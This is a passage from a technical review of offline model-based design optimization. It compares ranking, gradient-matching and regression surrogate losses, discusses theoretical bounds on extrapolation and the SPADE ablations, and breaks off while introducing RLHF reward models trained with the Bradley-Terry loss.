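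The text-mixture task provides new information because it lies outside Design-Bench. It has only 472 training designs, the best of which scores 1.000. RaM reached 0.982 and MATCH-OPT 0.850, while ordinary gradient ascent reached 0.998. None of the three found a design better than the best one in the training data, and the newer losses gave no advantage over regression.

The winner, SPADE, combines the two kinds of loss. Its surrogate is a diffusion model that predicts a distribution of scores for each design. Training includes a squared error on the average prediction, a pairwise loss with the same formula as RankNet, and a penalty that lowers predictions and raises uncertainty far from the data. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for designs with a high average prediction and low uncertainty. When Yang and colleagues removed the squared error and the pairwise loss together, the Ant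 score fell from 0.978 to 0.963 and the TF-Bind-10 score from 0.915 to 0.882. This ablation did not remove the two losses separately, so it does not show how much of either drop, if any, is due to the pairwise loss.

Gradient ascent did much better on Ant in one of their baselines, which used the average prediction of a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. The Gaussian process learns from the measured values, as ordinary regression does. This baseline scored 0.948, compared with 0.293 for the neural network and 0.904 for RaM. Far from the data, a Gaussian process's predictions usually approach a constant, so false peaks are less likely to form there. On the DNA tasks the same surrogate did poorly, scoring 0.770 on TF-Bind-8, compared with 0.923 for the neural network.

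## Whether a learned order or gradient holds beyond the data

A Gaussian process and a neural network can fit the same measurements and behave very differently away from them, and the data cannot settle which is right there. Suppose that researchers have measured every design between 0 and 3 without noise and found the familiar curve $8x - x^2$. At least two objectives agree with all of these measurements:

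$$f_{\text{down}}(x) = 8x - x^2, \qquad f_{\text{up}}(x) = \begin{cases} 8x - x^2 & x \le 3 \\ 15 + 2(x-3) + (x-3)^2 & x > 3. \end{cases}$$

At $x = 3$ both have a score of 15 and a slope of 2, so the data contain no hint of the split.

| Design $x$ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under $f_{\text{down}}$ | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Score under $f_{\text{up}}$ | 15 | 18 | 23 | 30 | 39 |
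| Slope of $f_{\text{down}}$ | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Slope of $f_{\text{up}}$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

From $x = 4$ onward, the two functions put every pair of designs in opposite orders. If both are equally likely to be the truth, any training procedure gets half of these pairs wrong on average, whichever loss it uses. Gradients are no easier. At $x = 5$ the two slopes differ by 8, so any predicted slope is off by at least 4 for one of the functions. (The curvature of $f_{\text{up}}$ jumps at $x = 3$, but spreading the jump over a short interval makes the function as smooth as one likes and leaves the argument intact.)

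A search could still improve on the data here. The design $x = 4$ scores 16 or 18, both better than 15, while $x = 7$ scores 7 or 39. But stopping at 4 is safe only if nothing worse than $f_{\text{down}}$ is possible, and the measurements alone can't establish that.

### Assumptions that settle the order

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three groups. A parametric assumption fixes the formula up to a few constants. If the objective is known to be a parabola, for example, three exact measurements determine it everywhere. A functional constraint assumes that some property of the function, such as smoothness or a steady upward trend, also holds beyond the data. A mechanistic assumption relies on known physics or causes.

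A smoothness assumption helps only if it sets a numerical bound, and even then only to a limited extent. A bound on the objective's steepness limits how far the score can move from the nearest measurement, but not in which direction, so it doesn't determine the order of designs beyond the data. A bound on how fast the slope can change is more useful. Suppose the slope is 2 at $x = 3$ and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At distance $t$ beyond $x = 3$, it then lies between $2 - 2t$ and $2 + 2t$. The score must therefore rise until $x = 4$, which makes $x = 4$ a guaranteed improvement over $x = 3$, but after that it may rise or fall. The functions $f_{\text{down}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are the two extremes allowed by this assumption.

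Pfister and Bühlmann take the numbers from the data. They assume that the derivatives of some chosen order are no more extreme outside the data than inside. Taylor's theorem then gives upper and lower bounds on the function, which usually widen with distance from the data. These bounds depend heavily on the chosen order. In the example, the measured slopes run from 2 to 8, so the first-order version implies that the score rises forever. The measured second derivative is $-2$ throughout, so the second-order version implies that the objective is $f_{\text{down}}$, which falls after $x = 4$. Both versions fit the data perfectly, but they rank the designs beyond 4 in opposite orders.

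Knowing the general shape may not be enough either, because a straight line of slope 2 and the falling parabola are both concave continuations of the data. *Adaptive Sampling for Convex Regression* (2018) proves a related result, that two convex functions can agree at every point in a limited set of measured points and still differ by a set amount elsewhere.

The difficulty can remain even when the data come from the whole design space. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible. A model can learn to predict the coverage of most choices, and a simple greedy algorithm that can query the true function always reaches at least 63 percent of the best coverage. Yet no algorithm given only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee any fixed fraction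 of the best coverage, whatever distribution the samples come from. Qian and colleagues review similar proofs for other problems, including the minimization of convex functions. In these constructions, the optimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the samples are enough to predict almost every value but not to find the optimum. These results apply to every algorithm that learns from samples, including those that use a ranking loss.

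### A bound on ranking error

Lyu and colleagues offer the most developed theory of what ranking can achieve in offline design. They call a design near-optimal if its true score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Their ranking error is the probability that the surrogate fails to put a random near-optimal design above a random design from the rest. For $m$ training designs, they state that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

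$$\text{ranking error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + 2\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}} + \Delta_\varepsilon .$$

The training error is the share of training pairs that the surrogate misorders. The Rademacher complexity, $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$, measures how well the class of surrogates can fit random labels, so it is larger for more flexible models. The last term, $\Delta_\varepsilon$, accounts for distribution shift and is the largest difference, over all surrogates in the class, between the error on training pairs and the error on the pairs that matter.

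For a flexible network, this last term can be close to its maximum of 1. If the near-optimal designs lie outside the data, some setting of the weights ranks all the training pairs correctly but gives every near-optimal design a very low score. The upper bound on the probability is then about 1, so it is uninformative.

Lyu and colleagues next replace $\Delta_\varepsilon$ with a term based on Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are piles of sand, this is the shortest average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. The new term is the sum of two such distances, multiplied by $L$, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. The first distance is from the near-optimal designs to the better designs in the training pairs, and the second is from the remaining designs to the worse ones. The result is informative only if the new term is well below 1.

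A final version splits the first distance into the average distance from a near-optimal design to the nearest data, plus a "calibration" term. The proof by Lyu and colleagues sets this second term to the diameter of the data (the largest distance between any two points in the region the data occupy), although they describe the term as typically small. In the one-dimensional example, designs within 0.5 of the best score under $f_{\text{down}}$ lie about 1 unit from the data on average, and the diameter is 3. With 60 independent standardized coordinates, two typical designs are already about 11 units apart. The average distance to the data, which is meant to capture the difficulty of extrapolation, can therefore be the smaller part of the bound.

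This theory motivates DAR's focus on the top designs in the dataset. If these designs lie closer to the true optimum than the others do, giving them more weight reduces the Wasserstein distance. But reweighting adds no new designs, so the distance cannot fall below the average gap between near-optimal designs and the nearest data.

A very low ranking error, like high pairwise accuracy, doesn't guarantee a good result. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the search, which may fail even when the ranking is correct if the surrogate's gradients are unstable.

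### The comparison with regression

To compare ranking with squared error, Lyu and colleagues assume that every near-optimal design beats every other design by at least $\gamma$. As with noisy averages, a surrogate can misorder such a pair only if one of its two predictions is off by at least $\gamma/2$. From this they derive

$$\text{ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\left(\text{training MSE} + 2\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}\right),$$

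where $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ is now the complexity of the squared-error losses. They conclude that ranking provably outperforms regression when $\gamma$ is small, the ranking model fits its training pairs well and the distribution shift is moderate.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because both results are upper bounds. A method with a looser bound may still have the smaller error.

The two bounds also assume different data. The regression bound has no shift term because its proof assumes that half of the training designs are near-optimal. Under that assumption, the ranking method's shift term would vanish too, because the method could form exactly the pairs it needs. But a real offline dataset may contain no near-optimal designs, so the regression bound would need a shift term to cover such data.

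If scores vary continuously, some designs just inside the near-optimal set score almost the same as designs just outside it, so the gap $\gamma$ is zero and the bound is infinite. For a finite table, the gap can be positive but tiny. With 65,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, $8/\gamma^2$ is about 34 billion. The bound is this large because the step that converts errors in value into misordered pairs is crude, so its size is not evidence that regression orders designs badly.

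### Does the error have to grow with distance?

Lyu and colleagues also claim to identify a regime in which "no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation". Their theoretical argument is that the bound grows as the near-optimal designs move away from the data. But a growing upper bound allows larger errors and doesn't show that they must occur. If the objective and the surrogate are both straight lines, two exact measurements are enough to rank designs correctly at any distance from the data, even though the bound keeps growing.

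The two-function argument gives the missing lower bound on the slope error. When the slope can change by up to 2 per unit, the possible slopes at distance $t$ beyond the data span a range of $4t$, so any slope a surrogate predicts there is off by at least $2t$ for some objective that fits the data. The learned order is guaranteed to hold for the first unit. Beyond that, for any order the surrogate predicts, some objective that fits the data has the opposite order. The worst-case error therefore must grow with distance if the surrogate uses only the data and this smoothness limit. Additional information about the objective may prevent that growth.

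A surrogate can, however, avoid overestimating any design by predicting the lowest score consistent with the data and the smoothness limit. In the example, that surrogate is $f_{\text{down}}$, and its maximum at $x = 4$ is a real improvement under either objective. But a search that uses it misses the much better designs that exist if $f_{\text{up}}$ is the true objective.

Qian and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask what accuracy would be enough. They prove a guarantee for gradient descent on a convex function, which corresponds to gradient ascent on a concave one. Let $G$ be the steepest possible slope, $D$ the diameter of the allowed region, and $\zeta$ the largest gradient error at the designs the search visits. After $T$ steps of a suitable size, the average of the visited designs falls short of the best score by at most

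$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt{T}} + \zeta D.$$

With $G = D = 1$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and 150 steps, the shortfall is at most 0.19. This bound is much better than MATCH-OPT's, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps and requires accurate gradients everywhere. But it holds only for objectives with this simple shape, and the visited designs still lie mostly outside the data, where nobody can check $\zeta$ without new information about the true function. Qian and colleagues say that the theory motivates their practical method, which builds training paths from the dataset, but that they do not verify the theory's conditions.

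### The Branin experiment

Lyu and colleagues tested their predictions on the Branin function, a standard two-variable test function with three equally high peaks. They trained surrogates on the worst 60 percent of the designs. The surrogate trained with squared error flattened the landscape and missed high-scoring regions, most clearly the one at the top left. The DAR surrogate recovered all three peaks.

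Lyu and colleagues then directly measured the error in ranking near-optimal designs, defined as the top 5 percent, against other designs within a distance $d$ of the data. DAR had lower error than both squared error and RaM with RankCosine at every distance. Error rose with $d$ for all three surrogates, which Lyu and colleagues take as confirmation of the intrinsic limitation.

The experiment is good evidence that training on different pairs can change how a surrogate extrapolates, but weaker evidence about the effect of distance from the data. The bound concerns how far the near-optimal designs are from the data, while the experiment varies the distance of the designs they are compared with. Because the training set holds the worst 60 percent of designs, a comparison design far from the data also tends to score closer to the top 5 percent, which makes the pair harder to order at any distance.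 Comparing pairs with equal gaps in true score would separate the effect of distance from that of the score gap.

The way the training set was built also favors optimistic surrogates. Removing the best 40 percent of designs leaves gaps in the data where the peaks are, so a surrogate that predicts high scores where data are missing will tend to be right. TF-Bind-8 is an extreme case, because no sequence outside its training set scores below any sequence in it. A rule that always ranked unseen sequences higher would order all such pairs correctly. In a laboratory's own records, the gaps may instead contain designs that an engineer avoided because they were likely to fail.

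### Objectives made of separate parts

Extrapolation becomes much easier when the objective is a sum of parts, the case that Trabucco and colleagues used to explain how offline search can beat its dataset. Take a design with two components, currently $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the score is $f_1(a) + f_2(b)$. Then for any replacements $a'$ and $b'$,

$$f(a', b') = f(a', b) + f(a, b') - f(a, b).$$

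If scores are additive and the original design scores 1, the first replacement alone scores 2, and the second alone scores 3, then the design with both replacements must score 4. Any two additive functions that agree on the three measured designs also agree on the fourth, so the two-function argument no longer applies to it.

*Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to sums over small, overlapping groups of variables. Its theorem bounds how far the chosen design falls short of the best. An important factor in the bound is coverage, meaning how much rarer a design is in the data than in the distribution the optimizer might choose. For DNA sequences of ten letters drawn uniformly at random, this factor can reach $4^{10}$, or about a million. If the score is a sum over groups of at most three letters, the factor is at most $4^3 = 64$, because the data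 need to cover only the best setting of each group. The theorem also requires that the groups not be too strongly correlated in the data, because if two components always change together, it is impossible to tell from the data which one caused an improvement.

Conservative training doesn't replace this structure. As Kuba and colleagues point out, optimizing an unstructured model that assigns very low scores to all unseen designs returns the best design in the dataset. More refined kinds of pessimism still need data near the optimal design, though not across the whole design space. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same condition for agents that learn from a fixed log of past actions. If the log does not cover the best behavior at all, improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

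Kuba and colleagues trained their surrogates with squared error. On synthetic functions of 11 to 41 variables, built as sums over overlapping groups of three, their method found better designs than ordinary gradient ascent and the conservative method, and its lead grew with the number of variables. The method had to infer the groups from the data, but the functions did have the kind of structure it assumes. It did less well on Design-Bench. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, it scored 0.811 on TF-Bind-8, against 0.969 for ordinary gradient ascent, and 0.481 on Superconductor, against 0.510.

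Separate parts also show where order might extrapolate better than values. Suppose that an assay reports $e^f$ instead of $f$. The three measured scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and adding up the effects predicts 24.8 for the combination, less than half the true 54.6. But if each replacement is an improvement on its own, order alone is enough to conclude that the combination is better than all three measured designs, under any increasing distortion. If one replacement helps and the other hurts, whether the combination beats the original depends on the sizes of the two effects, which the order of the three measurements doesn't reveal. Comparisons among many other designs may reveal them, as in the experiments of Brookes and colleagues, where a pairwise loss recovered a simple function behind a distorted score. A ranking loss can therefore help with extrapolation when the distortion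 hides a simple structure and the surrogate tends to find it.

Researchers have to test how often real objectives have such structure. In *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, a purely additive model explained 59 to 82 percent of the variation in the brightness of held-out fluorescent proteins, depending on the protein. *D-LIM* is a neural network built on the more specific assumption that mutations affect fitness through a few biochemical quantities. It can predict beyond the training data, but only after researchers measure those quantities for some of the mutants.

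### Testing the designs that search finds

The most direct laboratory evidence comes from Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*. They used different types of model, all trained on the same data from variants of the protein GB1 with one or two mutations. They searched each model for better variants, then made and tested thousands of the results.

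They first trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks agreed closely on variants within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged increasingly beyond that, with some predictions too extreme to be plausible. This is an example of the two-function argument, with 100 functions instead of two. On a separate set of variants with three and four mutations, the predicted order was much less accurate than near the data, but still clearly better than chance.

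The searches produced designs with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. The linear model and the simple fully connected network did best, and nearly all of their designs with five and ten mutations bound the target more strongly than the natural protein. The individual convolutional and graph networks produced few such strong binders at ten mutations. Success fell sharply for every model beyond ten mutations. All five of the 20-mutation designs tested individually bound more weakly than the natural protein.

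The linear model was clearly the worst at predicting the held-out variants with three and four mutations. Those mutations were at four positions known to interact strongly, and an additive model cannot represent interactions. The search could choose other positions, and every mutation that the linear and fully connected models proposed was beneficial on its own. Designs that combined up to about ten such mutations worked, but designs with more did not. How well a model ranked held-out designs was therefore a poor guide to which model's search would produce working designs.

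Combining models also helped. Taking the median or the 5th percentile of the 100 convolutional networks' predictions gave designs about as good as those of the simple models, although the individual networks did worse. The networks' errors must have differed enough for combining the predictions to remove many of them. This is more encouraging than the small gain from voting among three surrogates in Chen and colleagues' method, though the tasks are too different to compare closely.

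*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that plain gradient ascent did surprisingly well in an offline test on DNA sequences that control gene activity. The paper suggests that the data distribution may explain this but leaves the question open.

None of these laboratory results compares a ranking or gradient-matching loss with squared error. In the papers that propose the new losses, Tan and colleagues measure accuracy on withheld designs, Hoang and colleagues near the center of the data in the Shekel test, and Lyu and colleagues on Branin designs grouped by distance. A more decisive experiment would train the same network with each loss, run the same search, and compare the surrogate's order and slopes with the true ones at every design the search visits. TF-Bind-8 would be convenient for checking order because it has a complete table of true scores.

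## Searching with scores that have no absolute meaning

Even if a surrogate ranks designs correctly beyond the training data, someone still has to choose a step size for gradient ascent, decide when to stop, and judge whether the top-ranked design is worth building. These choices normally rely on predicted objective values, which a surrogate trained only to rank designs doesn't provide.

Step size is the simplest case. Let $s(x)$ be the surrogate's output, and replace it with $e^{10s(x)}$. No two designs change places, but

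$$\nabla e^{10s(x)} = 10\,e^{10s(x)}\,\nabla s(x).$$

The factor in front of $\nabla s$ is 10 where $s = 0$ and about 220,000 where $s = 1$. Steps are therefore about 22,000 times longer at $s = 1$, and a step size that works at one end is useless at the other.

### What normalization corrects

Tan and colleagues point out that each ranking loss can leave the outputs on a different scale, which would mean tuning the search separately for each one. Their remedy in RaM is to run the trained surrogate on the whole training set, compute the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of its outputs, and search

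$$\frac{\hat f_\theta(x) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}.$$

This gives the outputs the same scale as those of a regression surrogate trained on standardized scores, so a ranking surrogate can reuse the regression surrogate's search settings. Only the division matters for gradient ascent, because subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged.

Dividing the outputs by their spread removes a constant scale factor, but it doesn't make a nonlinear relationship with $s$ linear. The table shows how fast three normalized outputs rise per unit of $s$, assuming $s$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the training data.

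| Output before normalization | At $s = 0$ | At $s = 0.5$ | At $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| $1000s + 50$ | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| $e^{10s}$ | 0.002 | 0.34 | 50 |

The exponential output still varies 22,000-fold in slope. Its steps are about 1,500 times too short at one end and 14 times too long at the other.

RaM's two main losses mostly avoid this problem. They determine the spacing of the predictions up to a scale or an offset, so after normalization, a surrogate that fits perfectly outputs the standardized scores. RankNet and ListMLE don't determine the spacing, and neither does the margin loss in DAR, to which Lyu and colleagues apply the same normalization. On DAR's main training pairs, the loss is zero if the surrogate outputs 0.4 for the whole top fifth of the dataset and 0 for everything else. Normalization makes that step 2.5 standard deviations high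 but leaves the surrogate flat within the top fifth, where the search starts.

The choice of optimizer can matter more than normalization, because Adam already cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. If the searches behind RaM's main results used Adam, as those in the correlation study did, normalization should have had little effect. In the ablation, it raised the average score by 0.013 for RankCosine and 0.009 for ListNet, but also by 0.008 for squared error, where normalization was hardly necessary. Dividing each gradient by its length, the earlier fix for $e^{f}$, also handles curved distortions, but the search then needs a shrinking step size to settle at a peak because it no longer slows down nearby.

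Another option is to learn the step size. *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning on the offline data to train a search policy for a given surrogate. Such a policy could in principle take shorter steps where the outputs rise steeply. When Tan and colleagues used ListNet in this method, the scores changed by between −0.3 and 1.8 percent. However, they also normalized the outputs, so the result doesn't show whether the policy can handle a distorted scale.

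### Whether a proposal is worth testing

Suppose the best known design scores 15, each further point is worth $1,000, and a test costs $3,000. A proposal that will score 23 is worth testing, but one that will score 16 is not. A surrogate that only ranks designs can place both above the best known design, but it can't show that only the first is worth testing. This problem doesn't arise in Design-Bench, because every method gets 128 free tests.

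A user can try to recover the values afterward by fitting an increasing curve from the surrogate's outputs to the measured scores. This also corrects curved distortions, but only within the range of the data. For example, the highest output of the earlier surrogate $e^{f(x)}$ on the measured designs is 3.3 million, for a true score of 15. Its output at the true optimum, $x = 4$, is 8.9 million. Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing staircase, is flat beyond the last measurement, so it would give this design a score of 15 and show no improvement. A logarithmic curve would give the correct score of 16, but the data can't confirm that the curve stays logarithmic above 15. Percentiles have the same limit, since they place every promising proposal above all the measured designs without showing by how much.

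Regression predicts scores in the right units, but those predictions may be badly wrong. The surrogate with the false peak predicted 35 for a design whose true score was about 6.4. Losing absolute scores therefore matters less than it seems to, at least far from the data, where a user shouldn't have trusted them anyway.

Some decisions require only the probability that a proposal beats the best known design. A surrogate trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gives an unreliable estimate of this probability when each pair of designs has a single recorded order. The logistic function turns the gap between two outputs into a probability, and training keeps widening the gaps. For example, a gap of 3 corresponds to 95 percent. If further training doubled the gap to 6, the probability would rise to 99.8 percent without any new evidence. Repeated noisy comparisons would prevent this, because the loss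 for a design that beats another 80 percent of the time is lowest at a gap of 1.39, but most offline datasets have one score per design.

Several ranking surrogates can also vote on whether the proposal is better. Voting is safer than averaging because each surrogate may have its own scale. If two surrogates score the proposal higher by 0.1 and 0.2 and a third scores it lower by 5, the average difference is about -1.6, even though two of the three score the proposal higher.

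### Declining to rank a pair

Some ranking methods decline to order certain pairs. In *Ranking with Abstention* (2023), the model abstains when two items lie close together, because a model whose output changes at a limited rate can't reliably separate nearly identical items. It incurs a fixed penalty $c$ for abstaining instead of risking the full penalty for a wrong order.

For offline design, this rule abstains on the wrong pairs. It would not compare neighboring steps of a search, because they are very close together, but it would rank a distant false peak above the best known design. A useful rule would depend on each design's distance from the data instead of the distance between the two designs.

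*Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) lets a trained ranking model abstain from ordering some pairs. Because the penalty for abstaining is hard to set, the method instead limits the share of pairs on which the model may abstain. The best policy is then to abstain on the pairs the model is most likely to put in the wrong order. But an estimate of that likelihood from offline data, like the surrogate, is unreliable far from that data. A 10 percent limit that works on held-out training pairs may be far too low for designs at the end of a search, where the model might need to abstain on nearly all pairs.

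Lyu and colleagues leave for future research learning with rejection, abstention, and ranking that accounts for distance from the data, so their method always returns a proposal.

### Conservatism without predicted values

The conservative penalty from Trabucco and colleagues is meant to prevent overestimation, but a score with no absolute meaning can't be an overestimate. The equivalent error in a ranking is to place a design above a measured one that is actually better.

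Simply adding the penalty to RankCosine wouldn't work. The penalty acts on how much higher the average output is on the searched designs than on the dataset. If this difference is 0.5, dividing every output by 100 reduces it to 0.005 without changing the RankCosine loss or the order of the designs. If the difference is −0.5, multiplying every output by 100 makes the penalty term 100 times more negative, again without changing either. Training could therefore keep lowering the total loss without making the search more cautious. RaM's normalization doesn't prevent this because it happens after training.

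Tan and colleagues left three methods out of their loss-swapping test for a related reason. RoMA (which smooths the surrogate), IOM and the conservative method all use predicted values in their training losses, so changing the scale of the predictions would change the balance between the terms. They also left out BDI and ICT, which weight each training design individually. The scale problem looks more practical than fundamental with ListNet, the loss used in that test. ListNet's minimum fixes the differences between the training predictions, so rescaling them would change the loss, and a conservative version could probably work after retuning the weight of the penalty.

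A conservative loss that uses only order would add comparisons in which a far-off design loses. Let $x_{\text{best}}$ be the best measured design, and let $F_r$ be a set of designs that a search on the surrogate has found at a distance of more than $r$ from the data. The extra term could be

$$\frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{z \in F_r} \log\left(1 + e^{-(\hat f_\theta(x_{\text{best}}) - \hat f_\theta(z))}\right).$$

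The radius is essential because with $r = 0$, every design outside the data should rank below the best measured one, and a search using a surrogate that learned this ranking would return a design already in the dataset. In the one-dimensional example, $r = 2$ would put every design beyond $x = 5$ below $x = 3$. This is correct for the true score $8x - x^2$, and a search that climbed from 3 in small steps would have to stop between 3 and 5, where every design scores at least 15. If the true objective were the one that keeps rising after 3, these comparisons would be wrong, and the search would miss much better designs.

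Such a loss works as a boundary. It can't be used to trade off a promising prediction against its distance from the data, because that requires a way to convert distance into score. RaM and DAR have neither kind of protection, since both train only on comparisons within the dataset.

### Adding regression back

Gradient matching loses much less information about the scores than ranking does. Exact matching over all pairs determines the scores up to an additive constant, so the difference between two outputs is still a predicted gain in the original units. The squared-error term that Hoang and colleagues add to MATCH-OPT fixes the constant. Fadhel and colleagues call value matching a redundant bias and train OptBias on the gradient-matching loss alone. The constant indeed has no effect on gradient ascent. To get actual scores from such a surrogate, a user could estimate the constant afterward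 from the average error on the training data.

It is hard to make a model trained with a ranking loss predict actual values as well, a problem that search engines and advertisers met first. An advertising system, for example, ranks ads by predicted clicks but also uses the click probabilities to set prices. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) shows that simply adding a ranking loss to a regression loss can pull the model's outputs toward two different targets.

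Suppose that two documents have click probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Logistic regression is best when each output equals the log-odds of a click, which puts the outputs $\log 4 - \log\tfrac14 \approx 2.77$ apart. The ranking loss in the paper is a form of ListNet whose targets are proportional to the click probabilities, so its best outputs are only $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ apart. No set of outputs minimizes both. Bai and colleagues resolve the conflict by replacing the exponential in the ranking loss with the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$:

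$$-\frac{1}{\sum_j y_j}\sum_i y_i \log\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j \sigma(s_j)}.$$

This loss is lowest when the values $\sigma(s_i)$ are proportional to the click probabilities. The correct probabilities satisfy that condition, so they now minimize both losses.

They tested the combination on three public search datasets, after reducing the relevance grades to relevant or not relevant. The table shows results for Web30K, which has about 31,500 queries. NDCG@10 measures ranking quality by scoring the order of the top ten results, where 1 is perfect. Log loss penalizes wrong probabilities, and calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates of relevance.

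| Training loss | Ranking quality | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.122 |
| Ranking | 0.458 | 23.8 | 0.550 |
| Ranking, rescaled afterward | 0.458 | 0.610 | 0.133 |
| Regression plus ordinary ranking loss | 0.467 | 0.624 | 0.151 |
| Regression plus compatible ranking loss | 0.468 | 0.603 | 0.128 |

The third row uses Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the outputs after training. This removes nearly all of the excess log loss without changing the order. But the compatible combination had the best ranking quality on all three datasets. Part of its lead over regression may come from model selection, since Bai and colleagues chose the regression models by log loss and the others by ranking quality, but that doesn't explain its lead over the pure ranking loss. In these tests, training for accurate values as well as order improved the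 order, which is some evidence against the view that value accuracy is a distraction.

In an offline test on YouTube search data, the ordinary sum improved top-ten ranking by 0.15 percent but made click prediction worse on both measures. The compatible version improved ranking by 0.13 percent and one measure of click prediction by 0.22 percent, but made the other measure, log loss, worse by 0.03 percent. In a live test on millions of users, the compatible version raised the rate of clicks from search by 0.66 percent, and YouTube adopted it.

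RaM's version of ListNet doesn't have this conflict with squared error. Its targets are exponentials of the measured scores, so exact predictions minimize both losses. Training on the sum of the two would be an obvious thing to try for a surrogate that ranks designs well and predicts meaningful values, but Tan and colleagues tested their ten losses only one at a time.

### SPADE

SPADE, which came first in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, adds a conservative penalty to its regression and ranking losses. In detail, training and search work as follows:

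1. Train a diffusion model to generate possible scores for a given design, and draw eight samples per design to estimate the mean $\hat\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma(x)$.
2. Add the squared error of the mean and a RankNet loss on 32 pairs per batch. Yang and colleagues call these two terms calibration.
3. Add a proximity penalty based on the distance $R(x)$ to the tenth-nearest training design. With $d = \log R(x)$ and $\mu_{\text{NN}}(x)$ for the average score of the neighbors, the penalty is
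$$\max\big(0,\ \hat\mu(x) - \mu_{\text{NN}}(x) - 0.02\,d\big) + \max\big(0,\ 0.02 + 0.005\,d - \hat\sigma(x)\big).$$
4. Run an evolutionary algorithm for 100 generations to find designs with a high value of $\hat\mu(x) - \hat\sigma(x)$.

The squared error gives the outputs units, so the penalty and the subtraction in step 4 are meaningful, as they would not be with a pure ranking loss. However, the RankNet term makes the predictions less calibrated. For two designs with scores of 1 and 0, the sum of the two terms in step 2 is lowest when the predictions are 1.40 apart instead of 1, because the RankNet loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

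The proximity penalty is also less conservative than described. Yang and colleagues want lower predictions far from the data, but the printed formula allows the mean to exceed the neighbors' average by more as the distance grows. The algorithm also evaluates the penalty only at training designs, not at the distant designs a search might reach. The penalty may help mainly by pulling isolated high predictions toward their neighbors, which smooths the surrogate.

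The ablation shows the best normalized score among 128 proposals, averaged over eight runs.

| Version | Superconductor | Ant | D'Kitty | Text mixture | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 0.519 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| With calibration | 0.538 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.895 |
| With proximity penalty | 0.542 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.897 | 0.882 |
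| With both | 0.546 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 1.019 | 0.923 | 0.915 |

The version with both additions did best on every task, and its gain over the plain diffusion model is well beyond chance on Ant, D'Kitty and TF-Bind-10. The penalty helped more than calibration on the four continuous tasks and less on the two DNA tasks, but each difference is about one standard error or less. Yang and colleagues tuned the weights of the two additions separately for each task, which favors the full version, and they don't state which score the tuning maximized.

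SPADE's typical proposals are unusually good. Its median design beat the best training design on five of the six tasks, and on Ant it scored 0.935, compared with 0.568 for RaM. The diffusion model probably accounts for much of this. When Yang and colleagues applied the same additions and search to a Gaussian process, the best TF-Bind-10 score rose from 0.734 to 0.802, still far below the 0.870 that the diffusion model reached without either addition.

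## Reward models trained on comparisons under strong optimization

Much of the evidence on how well surrogates trained on comparisons perform under heavy optimization comes from language models. People find it hard to give a chatbot's answer a reliable score, but they can usually tell which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these choices and then adjust the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the surrogate, and each answer corresponds to a design.

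The usual training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, which has the same formula as RankNet. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,y^-) - r_\theta(x,y^+)}\big)\Big].$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding an amount $c(x)$ to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 5 on one prompt therefore can't be compared with a score of 5 on another. This freedom is harmless for optimization. The best of several responses to one prompt stays the best, and the average reward of every policy $\pi$ changes by the same amount:

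$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) + c(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[c(x)\big].$$

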